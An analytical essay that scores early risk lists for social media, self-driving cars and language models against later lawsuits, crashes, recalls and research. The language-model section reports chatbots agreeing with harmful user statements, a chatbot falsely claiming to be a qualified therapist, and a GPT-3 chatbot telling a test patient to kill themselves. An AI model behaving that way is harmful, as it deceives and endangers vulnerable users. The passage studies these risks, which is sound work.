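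The closest match is in the recommendations, where ENISA asked what data networks pass to the makers of widgets. It said that someone should examine the privacy statements covering widgets that collect "survey responses from identified individuals", which is what a personality quiz does. But the experts treated this as a problem of vague privacy policies that clearer notices would solve. The paper does not suggest that one person's answers could expose the profiles of hundreds of friends, or that a buyer of the data might want to influence voters. It described only parts of the harm, and in a much milder form, so the harm counts as underrated.

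The official findings concern privacy and deception. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook, now called Meta, $5 billion in 2019. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 public statements by the company and its leaders misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). In October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. Meta says it will appeal.

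That figure is a poor measure of the damage. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and the jury counted violations by the number of people each misleading statement was aimed at. Nearly 44 million violations at $5,000 each come to about $219 billion, which the judge then cut. Meta argued that the state hadn't shown that any consumer was misled. Schuettler reports that the jurors also rejected the state's allegation that Facebook had made false claims about removing harmful content.

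### The addiction trials

Americans have sued over compulsive use more often than over any other harm of social media. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes thousands of lawsuits by young people, school districts and governments. The plaintiffs allege that Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube knowingly designed their products to addict children, with features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The companies deny this.

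Two juries found against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury decided the state's child-safety case against the company. That verdict cost Meta $375 million, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury reached the first verdict on addiction, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their products had harmed her health.

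The two companies asked the trial court to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported a few days later that YouTube had done the same.

No other young person's claim in the Los Angeles litigation has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers the court had selected for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. A second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of a 16-year-old from Illinois and an 18-year-old from Mississippi, reached jury selection on 28 October. Both said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at around nine. TikTok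 and YouTube had already settled with them, and Meta settled with one just before jury selection and with the other two days after it began. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported on 2 November that Snap had settled too, which ended the trial.

The largest settlement was with the states. In August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Later reports put the total at up to $18 billion. The terms deal mostly with how the product works. Meta agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop push notifications during school hours, limit features such as "like" counts, and check users' ages.

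In 2008 the Task Force told the state attorneys general that a child's temperament and family mattered more than the medium. Eighteen years later, state attorneys general argued in court that the medium's design was itself to blame. ENISA's experts had come close to this argument when they wrote that commercial pressure led networks to encourage designs that increase the number of users and connections. But they discussed only how this pressure affects privacy, by making people careless about accepting friends, and not how it might affect the time people spend on the networks.

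Because a settlement isn't a finding, the table includes compulsive use as a harm based on a single verdict, which is under appeal. If a higher court overturns that verdict and the row is removed, strict coverage rises to 29% for all three lists.

### What studies of teenagers find

Scientists disagree about how much social media harms adolescents on average. Much of the argument is about the size of a correlation and what it means.

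*The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 young people in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they choose and which background facts they adjust for. Orben and Przybylski ran analyses across that whole range and looked at the typical result. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Orben and Przybylski thought this was too small to justify a change in policy.

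Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reanalysed the same surveys in 2022. They objected that the earlier analysis had combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of around 0.2. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation, about ten times the earlier figure. Both results can be correct because the two analyses addressed different questions, and the second is closer to the one in the lawsuits.

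Neither correlation proves causation, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. The same problem affects the best-known figure in the Surgeon General's advisory. In a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. Murthy, who didn't claim to have proved causation, argued that the evidence was too weak to call social media safe for children, which puts the burden of proof on the companies.

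Experiments can separate cause from effect, though most have studied adults. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and got almost the same average, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish statistically from zero. He concluded that the experiments don't support the claim of harm. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed experiments lasting a day, in which people may miss their phones, with experiments lasting weeks, which more often show a benefit.

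An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be negligible for most individuals but might matter across a population. Suppose 10% of teenagers score above the threshold for depression on a scale that follows a bell curve. If everyone's score worsens by 0.09 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to 11.7%, or 17 more teenagers in every thousand. The average could also come from a large effect on a few people and none on the rest. As in the feed-ranking experiments, comparing individuals misses anything that affects everybody. For example, a girl who quits Instagram alone still has friends who are on it.

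A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. That seems a fair reading of the averages, but it leaves open the possibility of serious harm to a minority of adolescents, which the plaintiffs allege.

The Los Angeles verdict doesn't settle the dispute. Jurors in the civil case decided what was more likely than not to be true about one young woman's history with two companies. They could be right or wrong about her whatever the size of the average effect on teenagers.

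## Self-driving cars: the risk lists of 2012 to 2018 and the later record

The harm from self-driving cars is easier to establish than the harm from social media, because investigators can often reconstruct a crash to a fraction of a second. American companies must also report safety defects and many crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The early lists anticipated the problem that has killed the most people, drivers trusting the car too much, better than they anticipated what driverless cars do after something has gone wrong.

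### Driver assistance and driverless cars

People use "self-driving" for two kinds of product. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Driverless cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis, need nobody at the wheel.

The engineering body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere a person could). Autopilot is at Level 2. At Level 3, the car monitors the road itself, but a person must take over when the car signals. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, so they never need a human driver but work only in certain places and conditions.

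Driver assistance typically becomes dangerous when the driver stops watching, whereas a driverless car does so when its software meets a situation it can't handle, since nobody on board can correct it. A self-driving car being tested with a supervisor at the wheel can fail in both ways at once.

### Five early lists

The broadest early list is in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2014), a guide for policymakers by James Anderson and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They expected the benefits to outweigh the disadvantages, and many of the disadvantages to result from the benefits. For example, people who can work or sleep on the way to the office may accept a longer commute, which adds traffic. A briefing on the same research, RAND's *"Self Driving" Vehicles* (2014), lists five disadvantages: congestion, fuel use, lost parking revenue, fewer passengers on public transport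 and fewer driving jobs. Fagnant and Kockelman (2015), in *Preparing a nation for autonomous vehicles*, also focused on economics. They estimated that each car would benefit society by $2,000 to $4,750 a year, and named cost, liability, licensing, security and privacy as the main barriers.

RAND's guide discussed physical danger mostly in its chapter on the technology. Anderson and colleagues warned that drivers might have only seconds to take back control, and asked what should happen when "humans almost inevitably rely too much upon the technology". They called roadworks particularly difficult for software because signs are inconsistent and the road no longer matches the car's map. They warned that criminals might take over a car or a whole fleet.

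Petit and Shladover (2015), in *Potential Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, covered only attacks. They listed the parts of a car that an attacker could target, including its cameras and its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* points out that Petit and Shladover didn't explain how to attack the cameras or the lidar.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, asked how to show that a self-driving car is safe. Car makers normally test software against written requirements. But a system that learns to recognise pedestrians from thousands of pictures has no written definition of a pedestrian to test against. Koopman and Wagner called such systems brittle and noted that repeating a test may give different results. One of their suggestions was to monitor the complex software with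 simpler software that engineers can check by established methods.

The most practical list is in NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016). NHTSA asked companies to assess their cars in 15 areas, from cybersecurity to behaviour after a crash, though the policy was voluntary. It also listed 28 skills that a car might need, adapted from research in California, including navigating roundabouts, responding to roadworks, obeying police officers directing traffic and yielding to emergency vehicles. A car that lacks one of these skills could cause a specific harm, so the list can be scored like the others.

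### The crash dilemma

The most publicly debated risk was a moral puzzle about whether a car that can't stop in time should hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, put versions of this question to Americans in six online surveys. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. But people preferred to ride in cars that would protect them, and were less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to sacrifice its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

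For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues turned the trolley problem into an online game and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players generally spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Some choices also involved a character's occupation or social status, such as doctor, executive or criminal.

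NHTSA made ethics one of its 15 areas and mentioned dilemmas in which protecting one person endangers another. It also gave a more ordinary example, in which a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane and the car must either wait or illegally cross a double yellow line.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was at the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its reconstruction of the crash in 2019.

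| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as "other", an unknown object that it assumed was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Returned to "bicycle", found no room to steer around her and began a one-second delay |
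| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently |

The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres away when it first detected her. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

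Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake hard. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the software only slowed the car gradually and left any further action to the supervisor, who had been watching television on her phone. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The NTSB gave the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture.

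NHTSA's list of skills has a gap like the one in Uber's software, since it mentions yielding to pedestrians only "at Intersections and Crosswalks". Elsewhere in the policy, though, NHTSA expected cars to detect any pedestrian who could affect safe driving, so its warning counts as named. Anderson and colleagues said making sense of sensor data was probably the hardest part of building a reliable car. But they expected automation to reduce pedestrian deaths sharply, because software doesn't get distracted, so their warning counts as underrated.

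The changing classifications look like the brittleness that Koopman and Wagner described. But Uber's engineers chose to include the delay and to discard the record, and an ordinary safety review could have caught both choices.

### Drivers who stop watching

NHTSA's largest investigation of driver assistance ended in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use and set aside about half, for example because the data were poor or another driver was at fault. That left 467, including 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

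For 109 crashes, the investigators had enough data to estimate how long the driver could have seen the danger. The danger was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. NHTSA concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to overestimate the system.

These figures show how people died, but not whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Determining that would require the number of miles driven with Autopilot and a comparison with ordinary driving on similar roads, since drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

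In 2014, before Tesla had released Autopilot, Anderson and colleagues warned that Level 2 and Level 3 systems might increase some kinds of crash if people relied on them too much. NHTSA gave a similar warning in September 2016, after a Florida man had died in a Tesla on Autopilot, and suggested that cars monitor whether drivers are paying attention.

The warnings didn't lead to a quick remedy. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added more alerts through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued.

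### Cruise and the pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly registered a collision from the side, so the car began to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some crashes. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

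The car's attempt to pull over was in line with what experts had recommended. NHTSA's policy says that a car with a fault should bring itself to a stop, "preferably outside of an active lane of traffic". Anderson and colleagues wrote that a failing car might need to reach a safe place to pull over. This is usually good advice, but neither they nor NHTSA considered that someone might be under the car. NHTSA's section on behaviour after a crash is about when a damaged car may return to service, so the harm counts as missing from both lists.

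Cruise staff then tried to show officials a video that included the dragging, but the internet connection was poor and the staff didn't describe what it showed. The company's written reports to NHTSA also left the dragging out. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

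NHTSA's 2016 policy asked companies to record crash data and be able to share it, but didn't cover what would happen if a company withheld the most important fact. The concealment isn't graded separately because it was misconduct after the injury, not another way for the cars to hurt people.

### Blocked streets

By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Cars stopped in front of fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. The department alleged that two stalled Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this and said the ambulance had room to pass.

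A bigger stoppage came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that they piled up. Cars blocked junctions while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service.

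NHTSA named the trouble with emergency crews when it listed the skill of yielding to emergency vehicles. The power cut counts as underrated for both NHTSA and RAND, because both had considered a single car that can't continue and must find a safe place to stop, but not hundreds of cars that need help from the same people at once.

### Waymo's recalls

In late 2025, NHTSA investigated Waymo robotaxis that had driven past school buses while children were getting on or off. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus extends its stop sign. Waymo updated its software and filed a recall of 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). It reported no collisions in the filing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened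 after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software.

The pattern was similar for roadworks. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said three had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

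Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives a count of 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

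NHTSA's list had included both roadworks and police hand signals ten years earlier, so Waymo's engineers had good reason to expect them. The list did not mention school buses. It did include the skill "Follow Local and State Driving Laws", but that would cover any traffic offence, so it doesn't count as anticipating the one involving school buses.

### How the lists scored

The table compares the two broadest lists with the later record. The grades for RAND are based on the benefits, costs and technology chapters of its guide, and the grades for NHTSA are based on its guidance on vehicle performance. Petit and Shladover covered only attacks, so every harm in the table fell outside their subject.

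| Later harm or danger | RAND (2014) | NHTSA (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive drivers crash while using driver assistance | Named | Named |
| Software fails to recognise a pedestrian | Underrated | Named |
| A car drags an injured pedestrian while pulling over | Missing | Missing |
| Robotaxis obstruct emergency crews | Missing | Named |
| Robotaxis stall together in a power cut | Underrated | Underrated |
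| **Strict coverage of the five harms** | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| **Lenient coverage of the five harms** | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Robotaxis pass stopped school buses | Missing | Missing |
| Robotaxis enter closed roads and construction zones | Named | Named |
| Robotaxis disobey police who are directing traffic | Missing | Named |

The last three rows don't count towards coverage because the dangers they list led to recalls but no reported injuries. If they counted, strict coverage would be 25% for RAND and 63% for NHTSA.

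NHTSA's list probably scored better because it started from what drivers have to do, and people have been recording what goes wrong on roads for over a century. It was also two years newer, and NHTSA could learn from prototypes and from Tesla's early customers.

Coverage weights every kind of harm equally, so it understates how well RAND did. Federal investigators linked 15 deaths to the harms in the table, 14 in Teslas' frontal crashes and one in Tempe. RAND named the harm behind 14 of the 15. Of its warnings about physical danger, the one about inattentive drivers was the most important to act on.

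### Prominent risks with little harm so far

A choice between victims was not the central issue in any crash investigation described above. This is partly because such choices are rare. They arise only when a car can't stop in time but can still steer, and would hit someone in any direction. Cars that slow down early also seldom end up in that situation, which is probably another reason.

The puzzle also misrepresented the technology. Players of the Moral Machine knew exactly who was in the road and what would happen to them, whereas Uber's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other.

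Defenders of the research reasonably reply that cars also distribute risk in small ways, such as how much room they leave a cyclist when a truck is approaching on the other side. Over millions of miles, these settings could determine who gets hurt, and investigating crashes one at a time wouldn't reveal the pattern. The record gives little support to worries about dramatic last-second choices, but it can't rule out a less visible bias against some road users.

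Researchers have shown, by contrast, that remote attacks are possible. In 2015 two hackers took control of a Jeep from about ten miles away and cut its transmission. Business Insider reports that Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles to install protective software. The Jeep was an ordinary car with an internet connection, and a driverless car has at least as much for an attacker to control. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that there had been no significant cyberattack on a self-driving programme open to the public by July 2020. None of the later crashes, stoppages and recalls described above involved one either. The protesters who disabled robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023 did so by putting traffic cones on the hoods.

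The Jeep recall suggests that prevention partly explains the lack of attacks. It may also be that few people with the necessary skill have had a reason to try, which could change as fleets grow. Calling the warning false would be a mistake. Waymo's recalls show that one software fault can affect every car a company runs, and the power cut showed that a whole fleet can fail together without an attacker.

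It is too early to judge RAND's economic warnings. Waymo has 4,488 vehicles, out of more than 280 million registered in the United States, which is far too few to have a measurable effect on national traffic or employment.

### Crash rates

All these failures happened in a technology that may already be much safer than human drivers. The best published comparison is by Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo. They studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no one at the wheel, up to January 2025, and compared the crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%). At junctions, they had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles (87% to 99%).

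The first interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, but even its lower end would be a large improvement. The comparison is imperfect because human drivers don't report every crash, and the researchers had to adjust for the missing ones. Independent researchers should repeat the work. The result doesn't cover Tesla's driver assistance or other companies' robotaxis.

Deaths are harder to compare. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles is *e* to the power of −1.09*m*/100,000,000, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 275 million. Human drivers with the same death rate would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths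 over the distance in the Waymo study. The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious crashes, but it covers far too few miles to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers.

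## Language models: what the lists of 2018 to 2021 said

NHTSA could list the skills that a self-driving car needs because everyone knows what driving involves. A language model has no such fixed task. It predicts which words are likely to come next, and people can use it to write a poem, a contract or a blackmail letter. Without a single task to analyze, different experts began their lists of risks with the people who might misuse the model, the text it had learned from, or the ways a conversation can go wrong.

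### Attackers and their costs

The first of these lists, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), covered AI of every kind. It described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and grouped the dangers as threats to digital, physical and political security.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, argued that automation could make spear phishing cheaper. Ordinary phishing sends the same fraudulent message to thousands of people and fools very few. Spear phishing works better because the attacker researches one person and writes as a friend or colleague would, but this takes skilled labour, so it pays only for valuable targets. If software did the research and the writing, attackers could send convincing personal messages to many people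 at once. More people could carry out such attacks, including some who didn't speak the victim's language, and ordinary people would become worthwhile targets.

The same reasoning produced many of the other entries. Brundage and colleagues expected chatbots that win a victim's trust through long conversations, software that imitates voices, faster discovery of security flaws, and political messages tailored to individual voters in swing districts. At the time they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

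*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) left out unintended harms such as algorithmic bias, which had already received more attention than malicious uses. It also excluded mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, although it called such threats "real, important, and urgent". It added that people would certainly invent malicious uses that nobody had foreseen.

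### GPT-2 and the staged release

Three of the 26 authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, soon helped to write a much shorter list for one model. In February 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) names four malicious uses:

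- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing.

The announcement also allows for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". All four uses it names involve someone who sets out to deceive or abuse others. It mentions biased language as a further concern, but not the possibility that an honest user might believe a false answer.

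Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model at first and released smaller versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI meant the delay to give researchers time to study each version before it released a stronger one, and to give the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

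During those nine months, OpenAI watched online forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by mid-May. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing and got them to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

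OpenAI also built a detector that recognised GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy, but judged that this wasn't good enough for use on its own. For example, suppose a model writes one in every 100 posts on a forum, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both model-written and human-written posts. Among 10,000 posts, it flags 95 of the 100 written by the model, but also 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human-written.

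In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weaker reassurance than it sounds, partly because OpenAI had until then published only the smaller versions of its model, although students at Brown University had released a similar model of their own. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums can't detect skilled groups such as state agencies, which don't discuss their plans in public, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. They also expected misuse to become easier once somebody built a simple public interface for producing text in bulk.

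Later writers saw the staged release as a useful precedent with limits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose AI models, points out that a staged release may not reveal every use of a model. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because testers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. A staged release also fails if the model is leaked. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and how someone leaked the model 12 days later.

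### The GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has a section on wider impacts that mostly covers misuse and bias, and briefly covers energy.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) includes misinformation, spam and phishing among its examples of misuse, as earlier lists did. It adds fraudulent academic essays, the abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win someone's trust. The essays were a notable addition because the person misusing the model would be an ordinary student, not a criminal or a propagandist. The paper also offers a general rule that "any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text" could benefit from a powerful language model, but unlike the examples,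 the rule is too broad to act on.

OpenAI was still monitoring forums, and had found fewer experiments with misuse since the release of GPT-2 and no successful ones. The paper attributes this mainly to the models' unreliability. If a disinformation bot produces nonsense 1% of the time, someone has to read everything before it goes out, which limits the size of the operation. It predicts that developers will eventually make models consistent and controllable enough to attract more interest from malicious users.

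OpenAI could measure bias in GPT-3 directly. Researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. In other tests, the model used "violent" and "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions.

Specialists did not agree on which misuse of language models mattered most. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, leaves open whether to worry more about companies and criminals producing cheap spam or about governments producing persuasive disinformation. It also leaves open whether a language model would save a malicious user money compared with other methods.

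### Harm without an attacker

Two lists from 2021 dealt mainly with unintended harm. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that huge collections of web text overrepresent dominant views and teach models biases that can hurt marginalised people, and that developers fall behind in documenting these collections as they grow. They recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs before building a model, choosing and documenting data carefully, and looking for research directions other than ever larger models.

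In July 2021, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, turned to chatbots. Several of them worked at Facebook. They described three ways in which a chatbot can do harm:

- **The instigator effect.** The chatbot produces offensive content itself, as Microsoft's Tay did on Twitter in 2016.
- **The yea-sayer effect.** It agrees with something harmful that the user has written. "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own, but not in reply to a racist remark.
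- **The impostor effect.** It gives unsafe advice when the user needs an expert, for example about medicine, self-harm or a fire.

Their example of the impostor effect came from an earlier study of voice assistants. A participant told Apple's Siri that they were taking OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was safe to drink until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

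Dinan and colleagues also warned that a chatbot might agree with a user who said they intended to harm themselves, and noted that people are particularly open with chatbots about their mental health. A filter that checks each reply for offensive words can't prevent this, because the danger depends on what the user said.

They placed several subjects outside their scope, including privacy leaks, environmental damage, worse performance for some groups of users, and the relationships that people form with chatbots. They still used relationships as an example of conflicting values, imagining a companion chatbot that comforts lonely people but leaves some of them dependent on it and less willing to put up with human friends. They asked whether the state should regulate such a chatbot like a drug if it always told users what they most wanted to hear.

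### Weidinger's 21 risks

In December 2021, a team mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the fullest list of the period. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) set out 21 risks in six areas. The team labelled a risk "observed" if they considered it well documented, and "anticipated" if it needed further analysis to establish how likely it was.

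| Area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude some people; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
| Information hazards | Leaks of private information | Correct guesses about private traits; disclosure of other sensitive information |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, for example in medicine or law; leading users to act unethically or illegally | None |
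| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | Stereotypes in a chatbot's persona | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploitation of users' trust |
| Automation, access and environment | Environmental cost of running models; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work |
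| **Total** | **11** | **10** |

OpenAI's announcement had put malicious use first. Three years later, Weidinger and colleagues still labelled all four malicious uses only "anticipated", while they labelled false medical and legal information "observed". They called for ways to reduce the observed risks and tools to measure them, and for more analysis of the anticipated ones.

The labels are a poor guide to whether anyone had been hurt. The example of bad medical information came from a test in which a chatbot based on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to kill themselves. The evidence that models lead users into wrongdoing was that GPT-3 did badly on tests of ethical judgement. Yet disinformation was only "anticipated", although a student's blog post had reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology site, and few readers had noticed that it was produced with GPT-3. The labels seem to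 depend on how easily researchers could test for a problem. Anyone with access to a model can check its answers for errors or stereotypes, but fraudsters hide what they do.

Many entries explain in detail how the harm would happen. For fraud, Weidinger and colleagues noted that a model wouldn't save much on sending mass emails, which was already cheap. But most scams switched from an automated opening message to a human as soon as a victim replied. A model that could keep the conversation going would find the most gullible people without using any of the criminal's time. A model trained on someone's messages could also imitate them to ask relatives for money. The same entry covers cheating in exams in a single sentence.

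On misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues argued that a more accurate model may be more dangerous. If 1,000 people each ask one question of a model that is right 99% of the time, and all of them trust it, ten will act on a wrong answer. If the model is wrong half the time, they may learn to check every answer, and nobody gets hurt. The argument depends on how people respond to errors, which Weidinger and colleagues couldn't yet measure because the public had barely used these models.

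"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) described widespread unemployment as fairly unlikely in the short to medium term. It gave more weight to the risk that new jobs would be divided between a few well-paid developers and many poorly paid people checking a model's output. It also warned that a model could produce close substitutes for artists' and writers' work without breaking copyright law.

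### The passage on human-like chatbots

The entry on overreliance opens with an invented exchange in which a user feels anxious and sad and wants a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. Weidinger and colleagues wrote that people may credit a fluent chatbot with empathy and sound judgement, even when they know it isn't human, and may then rely on it where this is unsafe. They gave psychotherapy as an example, but described the possible effects on a user's mind as "psychological harms such as disappointment".

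More serious outcomes appear elsewhere in the taxonomy. The entry on sensitive information includes the risk that a model will truthfully answer a question about suicide methods instead of suggesting a helpline, and so contribute to self-harm. The entry on exploiting trust mentions addictive applications and compares chatbots with recommender systems that encourage excessive use. Because the taxonomy sorts risks by how they arise, no single entry describes a lonely user who comes to depend on a chatbot, treats it as a therapist and receives dangerous answers.

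### What the taxonomy left out

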